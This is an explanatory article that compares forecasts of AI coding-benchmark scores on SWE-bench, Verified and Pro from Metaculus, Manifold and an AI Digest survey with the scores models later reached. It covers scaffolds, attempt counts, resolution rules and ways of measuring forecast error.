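# Forecasts of SWE-bench scores compared with realized progress

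## What does a SWE-bench score measure, and how is a forecast of it judged?

SWE-bench is a benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, that measures how well AI systems repair real software. Its problems come from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Each problem is a user's bug report or feature request that a programmer has already resolved. The AI system receives the report or request and the code from before the programmer's change, then writes its own change. Its score, or solve rate, is the percentage of problems for which its change passes the project's tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023). The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

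Scores rose a lot from there, and people started forecasting them. Questions about SWE-bench appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mostly with play money. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, included one in its survey for 2025. Anyone can now compare those forecasts with the scores that systems reached, but quite often the two are based on different definitions of "a SWE-bench score" and can't be compared directly.

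### One task from start to finish

Task sphinx-8713 comes from a user's report about Sphinx, a Python program that generates documentation. The user reported that its napoleon extension formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when the `napoleon_use_param` setting was on. The user pointed to the code they suspected and gave examples for reproducing the error.

Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this kind of work. They supplied the full contents of the files that the human programmer had changed, so the model didn't have to search for them. The model had to answer with a patch, a short file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. It edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human programmer's patch checks the setting first. The model's patch therefore failed one of the project's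 tests, which generates documentation with the setting off and compares the output with what it should be. Tasks have no partial credit, so the model got no credit for finding the right function.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that two groups of tests determine whether a patch solves a task. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass before the fix and must still pass after it, which catches patches that fix one thing and break another. A patch has to pass every test in both groups, and the system sees none of them. In the original benchmark, 60% of tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

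A SWE-bench score is the share of problems for which a system's repair passes tests that other people wrote for their own repairs. Passing those tests is close to fixing the bug, but not the same. Anthropic looked through its own model's failed runs and found some that had solved the problem but didn't match the tests. Jimenez and colleagues warned that code can pass and still be less thorough or readable than a person's.

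How the researchers collected the tasks also affects what the score covers. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. Small, self-contained bugs are much more likely to pass this kind of filter than sprawling ones.

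### Three benchmarks with nearly the same name

Some of those tasks were nearly impossible because their tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. OpenAI paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped about 68% of them because at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which it released in August 2024. Most forecasts since then refer to this set.

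SWE-bench Verified is cleaner and somewhat easier than the original. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected 39% of its tasks to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark from the company Scale AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) set out to collect longer tasks that models were less likely to have seen in training. They left out trivial edits, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only a line or two. The average human fix in Pro is 107 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines across 1.7 files in the original. Pro also adds a written list of requirements for the model and, where it matters, the names of the functions that the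 tests will look for.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | 12 public Python projects | Test models on real issues instead of short exercises |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 | A reviewed subset of SWE-bench | Remove unfair or impossible tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | 1,865: 731 public, 276 commercial, 858 held out | 41 projects in several languages, some of them private | Longer tasks, less exposure in training |

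Faulty tests and leaked solutions have since reduced confidence in both newer sets. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended moving to Pro, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation.

The choice of problem set matters a great deal for a forecast. In 2024, OpenAI ran GPT-4o with the same surrounding software on two sets, and the model solved 16% of the problems in the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

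### The software around the model, and the number of tries

That surrounding software is called the scaffold. A language model by itself only produces text, so the scaffold gives it instructions, then repeatedly runs the commands it outputs and feeds back the results. Anthropic built a deliberately simple scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In a run Anthropic presents as typical, the model explored the repository, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the source code, ran the script again and submitted its work after 12 steps, though some runs took more than 100.

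The choice of scaffold can change a model's score enough to make a forecast badly wrong. Brand and Denain cite scores of 23% and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-4o in two different scaffolds. They measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, almost 25 points below the 57.6% its developer reported for the same model with another scaffold.

Elicitation means getting the best out of a model through the scaffold, the prompt and the computing power spent on each task. It can raise a score months, perhaps years, after training. When the research group Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it re-ran improved significantly, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The same page notes that Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, because the rest don't work reliably on its machines, and that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI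 estimates that its own exclusions changed the score of one model it checked by about a tenth of a point, so the difference in task sets is safe to ignore.

The number of attempts a system gets at each task matters more. A single-attempt score, often written pass@1, is based on one solution per task. For a parallel-attempt score, the system writes several solutions and a selection method picks one to submit. Researchers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reached 57.4% on Verified this way with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 49% for the same model in Anthropic's plain loop. They reached 66.2% when they selected among answers from several leading systems instead.

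In both of those, the selector never sees the hidden tests. A more generous measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k tries passes, which amounts to using the hidden tests to choose among them. This can inflate the score a lot. A system with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of solving it at least once in five tries.

This became a problem in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% on Verified for its model o3. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, who ran the AI Digest survey, refused to count the figure in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) because they took it for the best of five attempts. It's not clear that they were right. OpenAI's documentation for the earlier model o1 describes making up to five attempts and averaging their pass rates, which produces a single-attempt score with less noise. If OpenAI scored o3 the same way,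 the figure should have counted. Epoch AI, reviewing the survey a year later, listed 71.7% as the starting point for people who answered after the announcement. The best score that Binksmith and colleagues accepted for that month was 62%, so the two starting points differ by almost 10 points.

### Four ways to state a forecast

The simplest forecast is a point estimate. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best Verified score by the end of 2025 was 88%. Epoch AI reports that the result was 80.9%.

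An interval also shows how unsure the forecaster is. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community median, with half the probability on each side, and shows the quartiles around it. In February 2025, ten forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025) produced a median of 94.2%, with quartiles at 90.5% and 96.9%. The result fell well below that range. But quartiles enclose only half the probability, so half of all results should fall outside them even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. One miss is therefore weak evidence of poor forecasting, though repeated misses in the same direction would be much stronger evidence.

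Manifold's traders usually put probabilities on score ranges. At one point, traders in *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* gave a 59% probability to the 75–85 range and 31% to 85–90. Comparing two markets requires checking their ranges first. *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* had the ranges "70 - 84%" and "85% - 95%", so a score of 84.5% would fall in neither.

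A threshold-date forecast predicts when a model will first reach a given score. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), the community median was September 2025, with quartiles at March 2025 and July 2026.

### The rules that settle a question

Every such question has written rules for resolving it, which means officially settling the answer. These rules can matter more than anything the forecaster knows about AI.

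Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* concerned 2024. Traders could switch the question to Verified, with the full benchmark as the default if most of them objected. It resolved NO when the best Verified score was about 62%, so a trader who predicted the progress on Verified exactly and bet YES accordingly lost. Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) opened three days after the release of Verified, and its title has since been edited to specify that version.

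Judging a forecast also requires choosing which list of results to trust. The official leaderboard for Verified, kept by the SWE-bench team, shows the best scores anyone has achieved with any system, from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. The team also publishes a "bash only" view, which compares models more fairly by running them all in the same minimal scaffold. Companies also announce their own results, usually obtained with their own scaffolds.

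The two Manifold markets on the 2025 score differ on these points. The one modelled on the survey takes AI Digest's number as final and excludes pass@k. It also caps the computing cost of a task at what a human would earn for doing it, and allows for adjustment if a model has trained on the answers. The other accepts official announcements from laboratories and excludes ensembles of different approaches, which would disqualify a result like Stanford's 66.2%. A third Manifold market, *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, permits unlimited computing, so a system too expensive to count in the first market could still settle this one.

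### Measuring a miss

The natural measure for a point forecast is the forecast minus the result, in percentage points. The AI Digest median was 88% and the result was 80.9%, so the forecast was 7.1 points too high. Each task on SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 points, so the error equals about 35 tasks. A forecast given as an interval or a set of ranges can also be judged more crudely, by whether the result fell inside the interval or inside the range given the most probability.

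The error in a forecast of when scores will reach a threshold is the number of months it was early or late. If no score has reached the threshold yet, only a lower bound on the error is known. The best Verified score was 80.9% at the end of 2025, so the median forecast of September for reaching 90% was already at least three months too early.

The same error in points can mean very different errors in months, depending on how fast scores are rising. According to OpenAI, the best Verified score rose 6 points in the six months to February 2026. At that pace, an error of 5 points equals an error of five months. OpenAI's figures for the public part of Pro put the best score at 23.3% and then 80.3% eight months later, a pace at which 5 points equals about three weeks. Equally skilled forecasters can therefore miss a date by much more when scores are rising slowly than when they are rising fast.

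Percentage points are also an imperfect measure of forecast error, because they get harder to gain near the top. Suppose one forecaster predicts 55% and the result is 50%, while another predicts 95% and the result is 90%. Both are 5 points too high. On a 500-task benchmark, the first forecaster expected 225 failures and there were 250, a ninth more. The second expected 25 and there were 50, twice as many.

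Log-odds capture this. If a model solves a fraction p of the tasks, its log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. Log-odds are 0 at 50% and 0.20 at 55%, so the first forecaster's error is 0.20. They are 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%, so the second error is about 0.75, nearly four times as large. Benchmark scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. If that curve is logistic, it becomes a straight line on the log-odds scale, and a forecaster can extend it.

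By this measure, the AI Digest median missed by 0.55, about twice the error that a 7.1-point miss would give near 50%. The formula assumes that a score of 100% is possible. Brand and Denain thought 5 to 10% of Verified's tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling, the highest score a system could get without cheating, between 90% and 95%. Replacing the 1 in the formula with a ceiling of 0.95 increases the miss from 0.55 to 0.78. With a ceiling of 0.90, the log-odds of the 94.2% forecast on Metaculus are undefined, because the forecast is above the ceiling.

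## How fast did scores rise between 2023 and 2026?

The best score on the original SWE-bench rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to about 29% at the end of 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, the best single-attempt score rose from 49% in October 2024 to 96% in July 2026. Progress on Verified almost stopped in the winter of 2025–26, and then the best score rose 13 points with a single announcement in April 2026.

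### From 2% to 29% on the original benchmark

When Jimenez and colleagues got 1.96% from Claude 2, the model had to write each patch in a single attempt, using the files a search program had found. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced a score of 13.86% for Devin, an agent that could look through the code, run it and try again. Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the tasks, 570 in all, so sampling error could have moved the score by two or three points either way, which is small compared with the sevenfold rise. By the end of 2024 the best score on the full benchmark was about 29%.

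By then most developers had moved to SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4o scored about twice as high as on the original SWE-bench. A single curve that joins the two series will therefore show a jump in 2024 caused by the change of benchmark rather than by better models.

### The record on Verified

The table lists scores that laboratories announced for their own models. Most of the 2026 scores come from system cards, the documents in which laboratories describe their tests of new models. Starting with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's scores are averages of five runs over all the tasks, with the model set to maximum effort. The Claude Opus 4.6 score on Verified is an average of 25 runs.

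| Date | Model | Verified | Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | |
| December 2024 | o3 (before release) | 71.7% | |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 51.6% |
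| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | not reported | 57.7% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | not reported | 81.2% |

The o3 figure is the least certain because people disagreed about whether it was a single-attempt score. It also comes from a version that nobody outside OpenAI could use freely. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 69.1%.

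GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 is too small to show which model was better. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI left 23 of the 500 tasks out of GPT-5's test. GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% on the full set if it had failed all 23, and 76.1% if it had solved them all. Its true score is probably close to the reported 74.9%.

### When scores first passed 50, 75, 80, 90 and 95%

The date AI passed 80% depends on which results count. The strictest definition below requires a single attempt by a model that its developer was releasing to the public. The loosest accepts any method, including systems that write several patches and pick one.

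| Score | Single attempt, any laboratory model | Single attempt, model for general release | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | December 2024 (o3, 71.7%) | February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62.3%) | December 2024 or earlier |
| 75% | September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2%) | September 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, 80.2%) |
| 80% | November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9%) | November 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, 80.2%) |
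| 90% | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9%) | June 2026 (Claude Fable 5, 95.0%) | April 2026 |
| 95% | June 2026 (Claude Mythos 5, 95.5%) | July 2026 (Claude Opus 5, 96.0%) | June 2026 |

The choice between single-attempt scores and scores obtained with more computing power makes the most difference to the date AI reached 80%. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported 72.7% for a single attempt and 80.2% with more computing power. For the higher score, the model wrote several patches, Anthropic's software discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, and a scoring model chose among the rest. A 2024 forecast that AI would reach 80% by mid-2025 would have been right if that score counts, but about five months too early if only single attempts count.

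Outside developers also passed 75% before any laboratory did so with a single attempt. ByteDance's Trae Agent led the official leaderboard in mid-2025 with 75.2%, and it too generated several patches and selected one.

A very small difference in score can also shift a threshold date by weeks. GPT-5 missed 75% by a tenth of a point, or about half a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed it seven weeks later. An error of a month or two on a threshold question is therefore very weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, and a forecast of the score on a fixed date is usually a better test.

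Using scores from independent tests also changes the dates. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8%, four points below Anthropic's figure. The number probably comes from the SWE-bench team's bash-only runs. By that measure, no model had passed 80% in November 2025.

The bash-only results are also incomplete. When the programmer and blogger Simon Willison looked at them in early 2026, OpenAI's best entry was GPT-5.2, in sixth place. GPT-5.3-Codex, which Willison considered OpenAI's best coding model, was missing, perhaps because it wasn't yet available through OpenAI's API. Willison also pointed out that using the same prompt for every model makes the comparison fair but leaves out any gain from a good scaffold or a tuned prompt.

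Epoch AI's scores are not a continuous series, because it overhauled its evaluation in February 2026 and re-ran only key models. Its default graph now leaves out the older scores. The difference between an Epoch AI score from 2025 and one from after the overhaul reflects the new scaffold as well as the new model.

### The slow stretch

The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI wrote about the benchmark in February 2026. Anthropic reached 80.9% with Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, and no laboratory announced a higher headline score for the next 19 weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%.

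Other developers were catching up, with scores close to the leaders'. Steel.dev, a site that collects announced scores, lists models from Alibaba, Google, Xiaomi and Zhipu between 77.8% and 78.8%. With so many companies within a few points of each other, they may all have reached the same limit.

The slow stretch looks longer if scores from parallel attempts count, since Anthropic's rose only from 80.2% in May 2025 to 82.0% in September. It looks longer still if o3's 71.7% counts as a single-attempt score, because the best single-attempt score then rose by only 3 points between December 2024 and August 2025.

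SWE-bench Pro provides fairly weak evidence that the slowdown on Verified was partly due to slower model improvement on this kind of task, not just a ceiling on the benchmark. Pro scores were near 50% and had plenty of room to rise, but Anthropic's reported score rose only 1.8 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports a larger gain of 5.3 points, from 51.4% to 56.7%, when both models used the same scaffold.

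### The jump of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The average number of failed tasks fell from 96 out of 500 to about 30. On SWE-bench Pro, the score rose from 53.4% to 77.8%.

The size of the step surprised people who followed the benchmark closely. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong forum post, called it a "huge discontinuous jump". The commenter had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible.

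The rise was sudden partly because of how Anthropic released its models. It didn't make Mythos Preview available to the public. The next models in its ordinary line, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 87.6% and 88.6%, according to the wiki page *Claude Opus 4.8*, which copies Anthropic's figures. In June Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, which can lower Fable 5's scores slightly. Users of Anthropic's public models therefore saw scores rise quickly but in steps, from 81% to 88%, 89% and 95% over about four months.

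The jump also looks smaller next to the longer trend. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis on Substack, estimated that Mythos was roughly three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, its best benchmark, and a month or two ahead on many others.

A simple calculation on Verified supports this. A straight line in log-odds from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49.0% in October 2024 to Claude Opus 5's 96.0% in July 2026 passes through 56% in December 2024 (the actual score was 71.7%), 80% in August 2025 (74.9%), 91% in February 2026 (80.9%) and 93% on the day of the Mythos announcement (93.9%). Scores started well above the line, fell about 10 points below it during the winter, and returned to it in April. On this view, the winter was the unusual period, and Mythos Preview made up for its shortfall. Because the line depends on the July 2026 score, it describes the record but wouldn't have helped a forecaster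 at the time.

Kaliaperumal fitted the same kind of line to 14 scores from the same period. In that fit, the odds of solving a task multiplied by about 5.8 each year, compared with 6.3 for the two laboratory scores above. The fit mixes laboratories' figures with independent ones. It accounts for 78% of the variation in the log-odds, so swings as large as the winter's are compatible with it.

### The end of common reporting

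OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores on 23 February 2026 because it had found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Anthropic's comparison tables from April and June therefore have no Verified score for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Kaliaperumal lists 85.1% for GPT-5.5 and labels it as the developer's own figure, but that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to stop reporting these scores, so it is safer to leave the figure out.

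Anthropic kept reporting Verified scores for five more months. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives the 96.0% score. Its next *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers Pro and two other variants of SWE-bench but not Verified. All the laboratory scores above 81% in the table therefore come from Anthropic.

By July 2026, independent tests had also found scores in the mid-nineties, for models from Anthropic and other companies. Kaliaperumal cites results from Vals AI, which runs benchmarks itself, of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.4% for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Vals AI's figure for Opus 5 is a percentage point above Anthropic's own, and its figure for Fable 5 matches Anthropic's.

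According to SWE-bench's submission page, outside developers can enter their systems on Verified and the other official leaderboards. Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries to Verified in their study of who submits. The SWE-bench site still showed Verified results in May 2026, three months after OpenAI's withdrawal, but by then its default view was the bash-only one. A question that resolves by "the top of the leaderboard" could therefore resolve differently depending on which view the resolver opens.

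### SWE-bench Pro

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose much faster. OpenAI reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score in the tests that Deng and colleagues published with the benchmark in September 2025, and the 80.3% matches Claude Mythos 5's score.

Half of that 57-point rise had happened by November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.6%. Models are unlikely to have improved by 28 points in two months, so a better scaffold probably explains a good part of the gain. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, than in a plain scaffold that only lets the model type commands. Deng and colleagues used a different scaffold, so the 25 points can't simply be added to their result. But if GPT-5 could have gained that much in September 2025, the real rise over the eight months was closer to 32 points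 than 57.

The scaffold can change which company is ahead. OpenAI reported 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran both in the plain scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. GPT-5.4 did better in OpenAI's own tool, Codex CLI, but its 54.7% there was still 3 points below OpenAI's reported score.

The computing budget and the number of submissions also affect scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 Pro tasks for the UK AI Security Institute. They allowed up to 30 million tokens per run (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and up to 999 submissions. Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark where they were tested, and Pro was one of the two where telling the model whether its last answer was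 right helped most. A developer fixing a real bug rarely gets such feedback, so these results belong in a separate series from the headline scores.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro have also levelled off since June 2026, with Anthropic's successive models scoring 80.3%, 79.2% and 81.2%. Pro still shows differences between models that now score almost the same on SWE-bench Verified. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are less than a percentage point apart on Verified, but their developers report 64.6% and 79.2% on Pro.

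## How accurate were Metaculus and Manifold?

Forecasters on Metaculus came within two points of the best score for 2024. For 2025, one Metaculus group came just as close and another overshot by 13 points. Traders on Manifold also tended to forecast too high for 2025, and at the end of that year they expected further progress to take longer than it did. Most of these questions had between 5 and 30 participants, and several of the forecasts were recorded shortly before the question closed, when much of the answer was already known.

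The table lists the main forecasts, roughly in the order in which the questions opened. Ranges in parentheses are quartiles.

| Question | Platform and date of forecast | People | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score by 11 October 2024 | Manifold, September 2024 | 24 | 70% on 35–60, 26% on 15–35 | Depends on the task set |
| Best score on the original benchmark in 2024 | Metaculus, at closing | | 30.9% | 29.38% |
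| Date of 75% on Verified | Metaculus, at closing | | 2 August 2025 | 12 June 2025 |
| Date of 90% on Verified | Metaculus, February 2025 | 13 | 21 September 2025 (28 March 2025 to 24 July 2026) | 7 April 2026 |
| | Metaculus, September 2025 | 15 | 7 January 2026 | |
| Best Verified score in 2025 | Metaculus, December 2024 | 5 | 79.8% (74.5–85.4%) | 80.9% |
| | Metaculus, last estimate | | 81.8% | |
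| | Metaculus, Harvard group, February 2025 | 10 | 94.2% (90.5–96.9%) | |
| | Manifold, real prizes, February 2025 | 15 | 24% on 75–85, 58% above 85 | |
| | Manifold, play money, October 2025 | 51 | 59% on 75–85, 36% above 85 | |
| | Manifold, second market, during 2025 | 17 | 37% on 70–84, 61% on 85 or more | |
| Year of 95% on Verified | Manifold, December 2025 | 5 | 41% on 2026, 55% on later years | June 2026 |
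| | Manifold, May 2026 | 8 | 82% on 2026 | |

### From many opinions to one number

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly, as a percentage on yes-or-no questions and as a probability distribution on questions about a date or a score. The platform then takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50% even though the other two forecasts haven't changed.

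The weighting matters a lot in small groups. Metaculus has used a formula that gives the nth-oldest forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. With five forecasters, the newest forecast gets 32% of the weight and the two newest together get 57%, so two people can largely decide the result.

Manifold's traders buy shares in an answer. Each share pays 1 mana, the site's play money, if the answer is correct, so a price of 0.50 implies a 50% probability. At that price, a trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain 0.1 mana per share, and buying pushes the price up. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, the site first matches a trade with other users' limit orders (standing offers at a fixed price), then with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and changes it with every trade. A single bet moves the price further when the pool of mana behind the formula is smaller.

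Only administrators can settle questions on Metaculus, while on Manifold the market's creator settles them and moderators step in only in exceptional circumstances.

### Early questions on the original benchmark

Manifold's oldest SWE-bench markets opened when the best score was below 2%. In Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Unassisted] in October 2024* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), traders predicted the best score by a system that had to find the relevant files for itself. Three weeks before the market closed, they put a 70% probability on a score between 35% and 60%.

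Whether the traders were right depends on which tasks count. On the original benchmark, they were wrong about October. The best score on the official leaderboard had passed 15% by then and was only 29.38% at the end of the year, so the October figure must have been between 15% and 35%. But the same website ranked systems on Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset that costs less to run. *Agentic Coding Strides Forward*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Amazon's coding agent ranked first on Verified with 38.8%, which is inside the traders' favourite range. The market's rules named the leaderboard but not a set of tasks, so many traders were probably betting on how the market's creator would interpret them.

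Commenters argued about whether to count a 30% result for Genie, a coding agent from the start-up Cosine. One said that it counted and had raised the minimum. A strict reading of the rules would have excluded it, because Genie wasn't on the official leaderboard. Cosine had declined to document how it worked. The dispute made no difference, since the best score on the original tasks was between 15% and 35% either way.

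Another trader called the leaderboard's results fake and offered to bet 1,000 mana, the amount every new user gets for free, on the lowest range, 0 to 15, at a price of 7%. The order would buy about 14,300 shares, so other traders had to put up about 13,300 mana to fill it and win the 1,000. Until they did, or the trader cancelled it, the range's price couldn't fall below 7%, even though scores had already risen above the range. The price was 0.9% three weeks before the market closed.

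Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Assisted] in October 2024* was a companion market on the same question for systems that receive the names of the files to edit. That help can only make the task easier, so the two markets' prices were inconsistent: the 13 traders in the assisted market gave a score above 35% a chance of about 44%, compared with about 73% in the unassisted market. Some of the gap may come from timing, if the prices are from different weeks, and some probably comes from confusion, since traders disagreed in the comments about whether an agent's own tools counted as assistance.

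The market on whether AI would pass 50% in 2024, which resolved NO despite the higher scores on Verified, is even weaker evidence because so little was traded. Manifold lists 16 traders, the most successful of whom made 41 mana, and 470 mana in total trades, less than half of what a new user gets for free.

Two other early markets run until 2028 and let traders bet yes or no on each score separately. In Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?*, 26 traders at one point gave a 97% chance to a score of at least 60% and a 95% chance to at least 50%, although any system that reaches 60% also reaches 50%. They also gave an 89% chance to a score of at least 95% on the original benchmark, which contains the impossible tasks that led to the creation of Verified.

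Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?* had a larger inconsistency, giving a 77% chance of a score of at least 85% but only a 72% chance of at least 80%. A trader could have spent 95 mana betting on 80% and against 85%, and been certain to get at least 100 back. That's a profit of about 5%, but the mana would be tied up until 2028 and the first purchase would move the prices. Errors of this size can last for years because nobody gains much by correcting them.

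Devin's score of 13.86% set off a dispute in both markets. The creator of the unassisted market objected that Cognition had tested Devin on a small subset containing only pull requests. Other users pointed out that all of SWE-bench consists of pull requests, and that its authors had tested GPT-4 on a random quarter of the tasks. The creator conceded that these users might be right and agreed to pay out the bets on 4% and 8% after a few days. Creators settle their own markets on Manifold, and they may know no more about the benchmark than the traders do.

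The price of one Manifold market can't really be marked right or wrong. *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate* was still trading at 65% in July 2025, with 15 traders, after it could have been settled. Its rules counted any model that OpenAI's staff consistently called GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 in February. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified a few weeks later, but the market is about the 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench.

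Metaculus had a cleaner question about the best score on the original benchmark before 2025. Its median at closing was 30.9% and the result was 29.38%, an error of 1.5 points, or about 35 of the 2,294 tasks. That is a good forecast, but the closing median reflects nearly everything forecasters learned during the year. The same forecast would have been much more impressive in January 2024, when the best published score was 1.96%.

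### When would scores pass 75% and 90%?

Metaculus opened its question on when a SWE-bench score would reach 75% in August 2024. The closing median was 2 August 2025, but Metaculus resolved the question as 12 June 2025, so the forecast was seven weeks too late.

No laboratory had announced a single-attempt score of 75% by June, so the June date probably reflects the 75.2% that ByteDance's Trae Agent scored on the official leaderboard. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Trae Agent*, label that score pass@1, which is correct in that the agent submits one patch per task. But the agent selects that patch from several, so this is effectively a parallel-attempt score.

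Metaculus evidently didn't count every score of that kind, since Anthropic announced 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 three weeks before the resolution date. Metaculus may have treated Trae Agent's result differently because it was on the leaderboard, while Anthropic's was in a product announcement.

The median forecast date of 2 August was about ten weeks late if Anthropic's parallel-attempt score counts, and seven weeks late by the official resolution. If only laboratories' single-attempt scores count, it was about eight weeks early, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75% in late September. Whether forecasters were too early or too late therefore depends on which scores count, and using this question as proof that they underestimated AI means relying on one leaderboard entry.

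The forecast for 90% is easier to judge. In February 2025, the median of its 13 forecasters was 21 September 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% six and a half months after that date, on 7 April 2026. Trackers of announced scores included that result, and Steel.dev ranked the model first. If only generally released models count, none reached 90% until June 2026, so the median was about nine months early.

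April 2026 was still within the forecasters' interquartile range, which ended in July 2026. The lower quartile, 28 March 2025, was much stranger, because it implied a 25% chance that scores would reach 90% within weeks, when even OpenAI's disputed figure for o3 was 71.7%. Some of these forecasts may have been old. By default, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast that its author hasn't renewed for a tenth of the question's lifetime, but this question stays open until the end of 2061, so a forecast can stand for almost four years without being renewed.

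By September 2025, the median forecast from 15 Metaculus forecasters was 7 January 2026, still three months too early. Over the previous seven months, the median had shifted later by three and a half months, so the forecasters had noticed that summer's slow progress. But they still expected a gain of more than 12 points over the best single-attempt score within about four months.

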